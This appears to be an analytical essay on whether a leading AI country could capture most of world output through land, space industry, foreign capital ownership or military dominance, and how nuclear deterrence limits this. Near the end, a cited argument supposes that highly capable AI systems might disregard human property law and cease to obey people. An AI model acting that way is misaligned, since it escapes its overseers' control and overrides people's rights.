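Countries' shares of world output can still differ widely from their shares of resources, though. If θ is 0.1 and each country invests a fixed fraction of its output, a country that invests 10% more than the others eventually produces 2.4 times as much per unit of resources. A country with 10% better technology produces 2.6 times as much. If θ is 0.5, these multiples fall to 1.1 and 1.2. Output shares therefore settle close to resource shares only if technology becomes nearly identical everywhere, or if resources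 are so scarce that more machines are of little use without them. The second condition seems likely once countries have covered their usable land, because machines produce nothing without energy.

Some governments would also stop converting land to industrial use earlier than others. A country that kept its farms and forests would produce a smaller share of world output than its territory allows. Cheap fusion would make land matter much less.

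### Rich countries with little land

Japan produces about 4% of world output on 0.3% of the world's land. Solar panels covering all of Singapore would yield about 29 gigawatts, less than its economy already uses. Both countries are rich because they sell things that other countries cannot make as well or as cheaply, and buy fuel and ore with the proceeds.

Their success shows that small countries can prosper while technology differs between countries and resources are cheap. It is little evidence about a world in which everyone can make everything equally well. Japan could still import energy to run its factories, but the energy's owners could build the same factories next to their own power stations and save the cost of transport. Japan would keep an advantage only in things that others cannot copy, such as holidays in Kyoto.

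A leading nation short of land could use its temporary wealth to buy some. The United States got roughly two-fifths of its present land by buying Louisiana from France in 1803 and Alaska from Russia in 1867, though both times it bought an empire's claim to the land, and most of the people living there had no say. Sellers today would be harder to persuade. If they expected land and energy to become the main source of wealth once technology stopped improving, they would charge accordingly or refuse to sell.

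Leasing land abroad is easier, but factories on leased land in Brazil add to Brazil's GDP, even if the profits go to Americans. To raise its own GDP, the leader would have to import the energy or ore and use it at home, and what it paid for those imports would still count as Brazilian output. Brazil's government could also raise the rent or take the land back once it no longer needed the leader's technology.

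No foreign state owns the high seas, which Forethought lists among the world's unclaimed resources. They cover about 230 million square kilometres, nearly twice the world's land outside Antarctica. The law of the sea forbids states to claim them as territory but lets states build installations there, and the output of floating solar farms would probably count towards the GDP of the country that ran them. To match the land of all other countries combined, the United States would have to cover about 112 million square kilometres of ocean, almost half of the high seas. Other countries could build there too, and they would have years to object while the United States expanded its solar farms.

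## Space industry as a way past those limits

Solar farms on the high seas would still be limited to the small part of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of that. A country that captured a millionth of the Sun's output with collectors in space would have about 2,000 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Davidson therefore argues in the Forethought essay that a country could outgrow the rest by taking control of the solar system's resources, as long as raw materials don't run short first.

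### Keeping a lead or creating one

In the proportional version of Davidson's argument, each country takes a share of space resources equal to its share of world output. Suppose a technological lead has given the United States 90% of world output. That share would fall once others caught up, but if the United States takes 90% of the solar system's energy first, it can keep that share. Rivals with equally good machines would have only a ninth as much energy to run them on. A country that started with 25% of world output would stay at 25%.

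In the winner-takes-all version, a country with, say, 60% of world output takes more than 90% of the new resources, so its share rises. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it would happen. It needs several things to be true:

- Industry in space grows from a small start by using materials that are already there, so that starting early is a large advantage.
- Rivals start several doublings later and can't make up for it by starting with more equipment.
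- The leader can hold on to what it has taken when rivals arrive.
- Other countries don't stop it by force, although they may expect it to dominate them afterwards.

Davidson suggests the United States might reassure other countries by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. The proportional version also needs the last two conditions, because a temporary lead becomes permanent only if nobody later takes the resources back.

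### Why the industry must build itself

Rockets can't carry enough solar panels from Earth to make much difference to world energy use. In the constant sunlight of a suitable orbit, today's panels would yield about 272 watts per square metre, compared with about 40 on the ground. Matching the world's current energy use of 23 terawatts would take about 85,000 square kilometres of these panels. At 4 kilograms per square metre, they would weigh about 340 million tons. Launching them into low orbit at $1,500 a kilogram would cost about $500 trillion, or four years of world output. Panels a tenth as heavy would still cost $50 trillion to launch.

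The alternative is to launch a small set of machines that make more machines from lunar or asteroid material. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models this for the Moon. The first shipment in the model weighs about 7.7 tons and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, 3D printers and three humanoid robots.

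1. People on Earth operate the robots by remote control, with a delay of about 2.5 seconds.
2. The machines build a second generation from crude lunar alloys. It is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work, and its electronics come from Earth.
3. Later generations make better materials and more of their own electronics, rising from 90% in the third generation to all of them in the sixth.
4. The robots gradually learn to work without operators, so that the industry can spread to the asteroid belt, which is too far away for remote control.

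The plan requires making computer chips on the Moon. Chips are light, but if lunar industry grows exponentially and imports all of them, the mass Earth must send grows exponentially too.

The process takes about 20 years. With 12 tons landed from Earth, the Moon ends up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. If the machines work at full speed and 41 tons are landed to support them, the Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues assume that energy use then triples every year, passing that of the United States after another 11 years.

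The model is a spreadsheet, and its creators call their assessment very rough. Its results depend heavily on how fast the machines work. The main case assumes 3D printers that make 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower speed, each generation could take ten years instead of two. If solar power is available for 40% of each lunar month instead of 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth as large.

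Launching the seed would cost far less than developing its machines. Each ton landed near the Moon's poles requires about four tons in low Earth orbit. At the launch price of around 2010, $10,000 a kilogram, putting the necessary 48 tons into orbit would have cost about $0.5 billion. SpaceX then expected to charge $1,500 to $2,400 a kilogram for launches on its Falcon Heavy rocket, which would lower the total to around $100 million. For development, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates $0.57 billion to $2 billion a year for three decades, or $17 billion to $60 billion in all. A dozen or more governments and several companies could afford even the higher figure.

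### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, considered the far larger project of dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that mine material and launch it into space, where factories turn it into more collectors, which beam energy back to the mines.

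Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that half of Mercury's material is usable. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about nine megajoules. On these figures, a new collector takes less than three days to deliver as much energy as was spent on it, because sunlight at Mercury's distance is more than six times as strong as at the Earth's. The project is therefore limited by the time it takes to turn the material into collectors and move them into orbit, rather than by energy. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for this step.

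Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last four. Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings, so the collecting area doubles about every seven months on average. (It can double faster than once every five years because each collector pays for hundreds of others while they are still under construction.)

The paper was meant to show that such projects are compatible with known physics, as part of an argument about why we see no aliens. It assumes full automation and contains little about when anyone could build the machines. It is therefore better evidence that physics allows very fast growth in space than that a country could start it within a few years of AGI.

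### How long growth takes and how long a lead lasts

The first set of lunar machines in Metzger and colleagues' model uses about 64 kilowatts. The table shows how many doublings it would take to reach much larger amounts of power, and how long that would take at two constant doubling times.

| Power to reach | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| American energy use today, 3 TW | 25 | 25 years | 2.1 years |
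| World energy use today, 23 TW | 28 | 28 years | 2.4 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 41 | 41 years | 3.4 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 72 | 72 years | 6 years |

Even if the leader's space industry doubled every month, it would take much longer than a six-month lead in AI to match world energy use. The leader could still stay ahead after that lead ended because, as on Earth, a rival that starts later with the same equipment and grows at the same rate stays behind by a fixed ratio until resources run out. The next table gives the leader's share of their combined industry.

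| Head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 67% |
| 6 months | 59% | 98% |
| 2 years | 80% | over 99.99% |

A six-month lead therefore matters little if machines in space take a year to copy themselves, but it is nearly decisive if they take a month. Doubling every year is close to current estimates for an automated economy on Earth, where machines don't have to cope with vacuum, radiation and a shortage of spare parts. Doubling every month would require much better technology, and by the time anyone developed that technology, other countries might well have similar AI.

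### Plans and projects in 2026

No one has yet built a factory on the Moon. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* describes a competition among the United States, China, newer space powers and private companies. In April 2026, the Artemis II mission took three American astronauts and a Canadian around the Moon and back, the first people to make the trip since the Apollo programme.

The United States has far more satellites than any other country. SpaceX alone has just over 11,000 of the roughly 17,000 in orbit, according to Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. This count probably overstates the American lead in the skills that a lunar industry would need, because most of these satellites only relay internet traffic. China has landed robots on the Moon and brought rock back twice since 2020.

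The orbital data centre, a group of solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips, is the closest thing to space industry now under way. The table shows what each project had achieved by late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* and The Business Times' *SpaceX wins government approval to launch space data centres*.

| Project | Stage |
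|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | Has an American licence for up to a million satellites and plans a first launch in late 2027 |
| Google, Suncatcher | Has run an advanced processor in orbit |
| Starcloud | Ran an advanced processor on a satellite in late 2025 |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | Has applied for a licence |

SpaceX's application to the FCC called satellite data centres a first step towards a civilisation that could use its star's entire energy output, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. But the company has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never pay. It still has to develop very large solar panels, better cooling and faster links to Earth.

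According to Mathur's *Data centres in space?*, the licence requires SpaceX to start by November 2033, to have 100,000 satellites in orbit two years later and to reach half a million by November 2038. Amazon, a competitor, suggested that launching them all could take centuries. At SpaceX's average pace since it began launching its internet satellites in 2019, a million would take more than six centuries. The plan therefore relies on much cheaper and more frequent launches with Starship, the company's new reusable rocket, which was still making test flights in November 2026.

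If each satellite used 100 kilowatts, the full million satellites would use 0.1 terawatts, only about 0.4% of the world's current energy use. That could still power a great deal of computing, and the United States would gain experience launching and maintaining equipment on a large scale. But factories on Earth would have to make every satellite, so the fleet would not grow by itself.

### What space law forbids and allows

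The Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space, entered into force in 1967. It has 113 member states, according to a space lawyer speaking in GZERO Media's *The future of space congested and contested*. The treaty forbids any country to appropriate the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

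The treaty also lets every country explore and use space freely, but it doesn't specify who owns extracted material. National laws have filled this gap. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell whatever they extract from an asteroid or the Moon, but disclaims American sovereignty over the place it came from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement that China has not signed, also state that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation.

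*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post on space governance, concludes that one actor could now legally take control of the Sun's energy by surrounding it with collectors. It cites spacecraft that already collect solar energy near the Sun without legal trouble, and companies that have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. The conclusion seems too strong, because collectors that left no sunlight for anyone else would look very much like appropriation by use, though no court has ruled on anything like it.

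Under the American interpretation of space law, a country can't reserve an asteroid for later, but it can mine all of it before anyone else arrives, and latecomers have no right to a share. This favours whoever can extract resources fastest, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more plausible than it would be if governments divided space resources by treaty.

### Could rivals catch up or interfere?

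In Metzger and colleagues' model of a self-expanding space industry, the 12-ton programme ends up about eight years behind the 41-ton one. A rival could therefore start nearly eight years after a cautious leader and still catch up by landing 29 more tons and running its machines at full speed. This casts doubt on their warning that the first nation to control such an industry would have a perpetual lead in industrial power.

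A rival can make up a head start of six doublings by starting with 64 times as much equipment as the leader did. If the leader landed 12 tons on the Moon, the rival would have to land 768. That would require putting about 3,100 tons in low orbit, which would cost $5 billion to $7 billion at the prices SpaceX once expected from Falcon Heavy. A rival 24 doublings behind would need 17 million times as much equipment, which no one could launch. The forum post makes a similar calculation for solar collectors. If a leader invested $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. That is only about 0.03% of a year's world output, though building and launching so much might take too long, as the post notes.

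In a reply to the post, Kokotajlo argues that any country able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that all such countries would be racing to do so. He thinks no capable country would let a rival get a year ahead, because that lead would be decisive. The post's answer is that a country losing the race on Earth might secretly start in space instead, for example by disguising its collectors as part of an asteroid mine. It gives this plan only about a 20% chance of working, and then not for long. Another commenter doubts even that, because developing the technology would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be very hard to hide.

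A leader could also try to stop rivals from reaching space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether someone could put so much debris around the Earth that other countries' rockets couldn't safely pass through. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* argues that this is less worrying than it sounds, because better shielding would protect rockets, though it would add a large but manageable amount of weight. A reply in *Could space debris block access to outer space*, a discussion of the same work, says that debris probably wouldn't trap civilisation on Earth for long, but that a first mover might use it to make catching up more expensive. Using debris this way would break the norms that Davidson assumes the leader respects.

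Rivals could also interfere with the leader. A lunar industry like the one Metzger and colleagues describe would depend on Earth for chips and operators for its first decade or more, so an embargo or an attack on launch sites could stop it. Later, a rival could shade the leader's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. The forum post predicts that this would start a race to build ever closer to the Sun, ending where the heat became too expensive to shed or melted the equipment. A late starter with better materials could win that race, so a head start would be permanent only if the leader could defend its collectors.

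Davidson, replying to the post, guesses that growth on Earth would decide the outcome before space industry did, because Earth has so much room for growth. Whether it would depends on how large a share of world output the leader needs. With today's solar panels, the United States has enough land to reach 90% of world output but not 99%. Space industry would matter most for gaining the last few percent and keeping them. *How to make the future better* stresses the second use, in which a country or company turns a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority.

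### Getting the benefits to Earth

People on Earth could not directly use most of the energy collected in space. Satellites could beam some of it down as microwaves, but if half were lost on the way, a panel in orbit would deliver only about three and a half times as much power as one on the ground. Beamed power would also add waste heat, as nuclear power does. Beaming down five trillionths of the Sun's output would warm the planet by one to three degrees.

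Space industry would therefore have to use nearly all of its energy in space. Computing is the most promising early use, because its results can be sent to Earth without shipping any mass and customers there already pay for them. Heavy goods are harder to sell. Iron from an asteroid, for example, would have to compete with cheap, plentiful iron ore on Earth.

Machines in space that only build more machines would still count towards GDP as investment. Under the Outer Space Treaty, each country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers, so their output would probably count as that country's. But producing so many machines would lower their price, just as increasing the supply of exports does on Earth. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, a billionfold rise in quantity would raise the value of the leader's output only about 32,000-fold. That would still be far more than enough to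 outgrow the rest of the world, though most of the gain would disappear at an elasticity close to 1.

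## Output produced, output owned and the power it gives

"Capturing" the world's output can mean producing it on national territory, owning the income it generates, or controlling its use, and a country can do any one of these without the others. For example, an American-registered factory in orbit would add to American GDP even if all its shareholders lived in Norway.

Gross national income (GNI) is GDP plus what a country's residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. The two totals are equal for the world as a whole, because income that one country pays abroad is income that another receives, but neither measures how much control a country has.

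### A German factory run by American AI

Suppose the German factory in Davidson's example makes $100 million worth of robots a year. If we ignore materials and wear, the money divides as follows.

- Wages: German residents earn $20 million, which counts towards German GDP and German GNI.
- AI fees: The factory pays $40 million to an American company for AI running in American data centres. This is an American export, so it counts towards American GDP.
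- Profit: The remaining $40 million counts towards German GDP, whoever owns the factory. If the owners are American, what they have left after German tax counts towards American GNI.
- Tax: Germany takes 30% of the profit, or $12 million, which stays in German GNI.

The table shows the result, in millions of dollars, for different owners, fees and data centres. It assumes that Americans own all of the AI company.

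| Factory's owner and AI fee | German GDP | US GDP | German GNI | US GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German owner, fee of 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| American owner, fee of 40 | 60 | 40 | 32 | 68 |
| German owner, fee of 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| American owner, fee of 5 | 95 | 5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| American owner, fee of 40, data centre in Germany | 100 | 0 | 44 | 56 |

In the last row, the AI company runs its systems in its own German data centre. All the production then happens in Germany, though Americans still receive more than half of the income. If the data centre paid its American parent for the right to use the AI model, part of the output would move back into American GDP.

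When one company owns both the AI and the factory, it sets the fee itself. By raising the fee to $80 million, it could eliminate the factory's profit and Germany's tax revenue from it, and American GDP and GNI would both be $80 million. Tax authorities usually insist on the price that an unrelated buyer would pay, but that price is hard to establish if nobody else sells a comparable system. A country's share of world output could therefore depend partly on the fees a few companies charge their own subsidiaries.

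### When producers and owners differ

Suppose world output is 100. In the first row below, the leader's residents own many factories abroad. In the second, the leader's AI companies make profits of 30, and foreigners own half of those companies.

| | Produced by the leader | Earned by its residents abroad | Earned by foreigners in the leader | Leader's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader owns factories abroad | 40 | 20 | 5 | 55 |
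| Foreigners own half of its AI companies | 60 | 2 | 15 | 47 |

The second case could easily arise if a leading country paid for its expansion with foreign savings. Suppose a country starts with 25% of the world's capital and triples it while other countries' capital stays the same. If foreigners pay for half of the new capital, half of the world's capital will be on the country's territory, but its residents will own only a third.

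Ireland is the best-known case of a country that produces far more than its residents earn. The figures below come from _GNI* and De-Globalised Results_, a release from Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

| Ireland, 2025 | Value | Share of GDP | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | €602.4 billion | 100% | 8.0% |
| GNI | €430.0 billion | 71% | 0.9% |
| Modified GNI | €334.0 billion | 55% | 4.7% |

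The gap between Ireland's GDP and GNI consists mainly of profits that belong to foreign companies. Output in sectors dominated by multinationals rose by 14.5% in 2025, compared with 2.2% in domestic sectors (CSO, 2026). McNamara points out in *Multinational investment a roaring success but Ireland needs stronger domestic performance* that American multinationals account for most of the growth.

Even GNI overstates what Irish residents earn. Foreign companies hold patents in Ireland and lease out aircraft from there. Statisticians deduct the depreciation of these assets before calculating the profits that go abroad, so that amount stays in Irish GNI. Modified GNI removes it (€69.4 billion for patents and similar assets, €10.3 billion for aircraft), along with €16.3 billion earned by companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland but have mostly foreign shareholders.

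If the leading AI country produced 60% of world output and its ratio of GNI to GDP matched Ireland's, its residents would receive only 43% of world income. An AI company could also shift recorded output to Ireland by transferring the rights to its models there, without building a data centre.

### What foreigners own in the United States

At the end of June 2026, Americans owned $46.97 trillion of financial assets abroad, and foreigners owned $69.39 trillion in the United States, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *International Investment Position* (2026). The difference of $22.42 trillion equals about 69% of a year's American output.

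So far this has hardly affected American income. BEA's *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (2026) shows that in the last quarter of 2025, Americans earned $3.4 billion more from abroad than foreigners earned in the United States. That was less than 0.05% of the quarter's GDP, and the balance turned negative in early 2026. At the end of 2025 foreigners had about one and a half times as much invested in the United States as Americans had abroad, so Americans were earning about one and a half times as much per dollar invested as foreigners were.

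Part of the explanation is what statisticians count as income. A foreigner's stake of less than 10% in an American company adds to other countries' GNI only when the company pays a dividend. If the company reinvests its profits and its share price rises, the foreigner gets richer but American GNI doesn't fall. For larger stakes, statisticians also count the investor's share of reinvested profits. AI companies that reinvest everything could therefore belong largely to foreigners with small stakes for years while American GNI stayed close to GDP.

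A successful AI leader might even look increasingly indebted. When American share prices rise, so does the value of what foreigners own in America. In the first quarter of 2026, price changes instead reduced America's liabilities by $1.18 trillion. These figures are much less certain than GDP. In June, BEA revised America's net foreign liabilities at the end of 2025 from $27.54 trillion to $21.87 trillion, partly because it had improved how it values foreign-owned businesses.

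BEA's totals don't show how much of the AI industry foreigners own, and a company's nationality is a poor guide to who owns it. Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman can invest in the private AI company xAI, but an American saving through an ordinary retirement account cannot do so directly.

### Who owns output once machines do the work

Ownership would matter far more if workers were no longer needed. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers to run them, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this check on inequality. Capital owners' share of income, historically 20 to 40% in developed countries,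 would then approach 100%.

This changes how much of the world's income a country could gain by owning capital abroad. Suppose the United States still produces 25% of world output and Americans own everything at home. The table shows how much of the capital in other countries they would also have to own to receive half of world income.

| Capital's share of income | No tax abroad | 30% tax abroad | 50% tax abroad |
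|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 40% | 83% | impossible | impossible |
| 70% | 48% | 68% | 95% |
| 100% | 33% | 48% | 67% |

At capital's current share of income, a country that produces a quarter of world output could hardly gain a majority of world income by owning capital abroad, because most foreign income is wages. If production were fully automated and the country paid no foreign taxes, owning a third of the capital in other countries would be enough.

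Trammell and Patel argue that in such a world, almost everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most and invest for the very long run. The same arithmetic applies to countries. If capital earns 20% a year everywhere, a country that saves 60% of its income increases its wealth by 12% a year, while one that saves 40% increases it by 8%. If the first country started with 25% of the world's capital and the rest of the world saved 40%, it would own half after about 30 years, or after about eight if capital earned 100% a year. It would not need better technology than other countries, and much of what it owned could be abroad. A government that can hold down consumption would have an advantage. This bears on whether autocracies could outgrow democracies, which Trammell discusses in Forethought's interview with him, *will automation cause runaway inequality*.

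Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their underused workers more productive. Income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person each country started with. Natural resources would help only a little at first, since they earn about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

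Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share can rise a long way without reaching 100%. It might stop at 70 or 80%, for instance because land runs short or people still do some jobs better. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, new machines must earn 33% a year to be worth buying, however many there already are.

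The obsolescence argument looks weaker if Binder is right that an automated economy could reproduce its capital in about a year, because returns would then be well above 33%. Albrecht's point about diminishing returns is harder to answer, since energy and land eventually run short. But the difference between 70% and 100% matters less here than for workers. Even at 70%, Americans could receive half of world income by owning about half of the capital abroad, if other governments let them keep the profits.

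In *Dos Capital*, Zvi disputes the assumption that people will still own things. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own property, they will invest better than people and end up with most of it. If they are not, he sees no clear reason why systems far more capable than any government would respect human titles to factories, let alone galaxies. He quotes Ben Thompson, who finds it odd in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that such powerful AI would still obey people and today's property law. The objection applies just as much to national ownership, because neither "American output" nor "American-owned output" means much if nobody controls the AI.

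Tom Holden, whom Zvi also cites, argues that only inequality in consumption matters, not inequality in wealth. That may be right about living standards, but it doesn't hold for power between countries, because a country that consumes little and reinvests the rest is the kind that would come to own other countries' industry.

### What owners abroad can keep

Davidson raises the possibility that American companies could capture most of the gains from production abroad and use them to buy most of the world's physical capital. At Davidson's ratio of four dollars of capital to one of output, half of the world's capital is worth about $256 trillion. If the companies earned 10% of world output, or $12.8 trillion a year, and spent all of it on capital, buying that half would take 20 years even if prices didn't rise and nobody built anything new.

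Competition between AI suppliers could prevent them from ever earning that much. In the German example, a fall in the fee from $40 million to $5 million costs Americans $35 million if they own only the AI, but $10.5 million if they also own the factory. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of past technologies usually kept little of the gain. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods that trains could now carry cheaply, not to the railways' owners or engineers.

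Davidson points out that host governments can tax whatever profit is left, even when American companies own the factories. With a 50% tax, Americans would have to own twice as much foreign capital to receive half of world income.

But governments that tax heavily may lose new factories to countries that tax less. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that the lower-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Robot factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, so they can be built almost anywhere. Albrecht adds that capital owners can escape even a worldwide tax by saving less, in which case workers bear the tax through lower wages.

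Tax havens stay small today because they have few workers. Trammell and Patel, citing Davidson, suggest that with full automation a low-tax country could attract enough capital to outgrow the rest of the world. Such a country might produce most of the world's output without owning much of it or inventing much of the technology behind it. To prevent this, other countries would have to act together early, before it became strong enough to threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions.

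A host government can also take control of a foreign-owned factory. In September 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany took control of the Russian oil company Rosneft's German subsidiaries, which had stakes in three refineries. Rosneft still legally owned the subsidiaries but no longer controlled them.

High returns would make investors more willing to run this risk. With a 10% chance of seizure each year, an investment that earns 5% loses money on average, while one that earns 100% still gains 80%. Hosts would also have more to gain from seizure, though a factory that runs on American AI may be worth little if the supplier switches the AI off. The threat of a shutdown only deters seizure if the host can't get a similar system from another company or from China. An AI supplier without serious competitors could therefore have more control over German industry than Rosneft had over its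 own refineries, even if the supplier owned none of that industry.

### Would a majority bring dominance?

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much money would help countries without the best AI. Davidson argues that if foreign manufacturers and governments earned large incomes, they could buy AI and advanced machines and take part in settling space. Kokotajlo answers that the leading company would keep its best systems and wouldn't sell anything that let a buyer compete with it for resources. If he is right, a country with a high GNI could live comfortably but wouldn't gain power from its income.

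The same applies to a government and its own companies. Forethought notes that if a single company outgrew the rest of the world, it would have to resist antitrust action and lobby hard to keep the government from intervening, and that the government would have strong security reasons to intervene, since industrial strength converts into military strength. A country's military strength also depends on how much of its output it spends on defence. If a country with 51% of world output spends 3% of it on defence and every other country spends 4%, the others together outspend it by more than a quarter.

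Nuclear weapons raise a more basic objection. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Before 1945, a state needed a large economy to defend itself, but now it needs only a second-strike capability, meaning enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. Winter-Levy argues that as long as a state can threaten unacceptable damage, economic growth gives a rival little power to coerce it on anything it cares about enough.

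Davidson conceded that his essay had overlooked this. He replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a huge technological lead, which would probably let it eventually remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. He called this argument more speculative, since it relies on technology near its ultimate limits. Winter-Levy doesn't rule out that outcome, and has written with Nikita Lalwani about how AGI might threaten deterrence.

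Stopping every warhead in a nuclear attack is extremely hard. If a rival can launch 100 warheads and a defence stops each one with 99% probability, the chance of stopping them all is only 37%. Economic size could help, because a leader could fire many interceptors at each warhead. Twenty interceptors that each work half the time would let through about one warhead in a million, if their failures were independent. But a good decoy could divert all twenty at once, and the leader would have to rely on a system that it could never fully test. Moving industry into space, which a commenter on the essay suggested would make nuclear attack irrelevant, would protect the factories, but most of the leader's people would presumably still live in cities on Earth.

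Deterrence therefore seems likely to protect nuclear-armed states from conquest for some time after one country starts producing most of the world's output. It does much less to keep them from becoming poor by comparison. Russia can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over American factories in Texas or mines on an asteroid. Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, and those that rely on the leading country's weapons for protection would be least able to refuse its terms.
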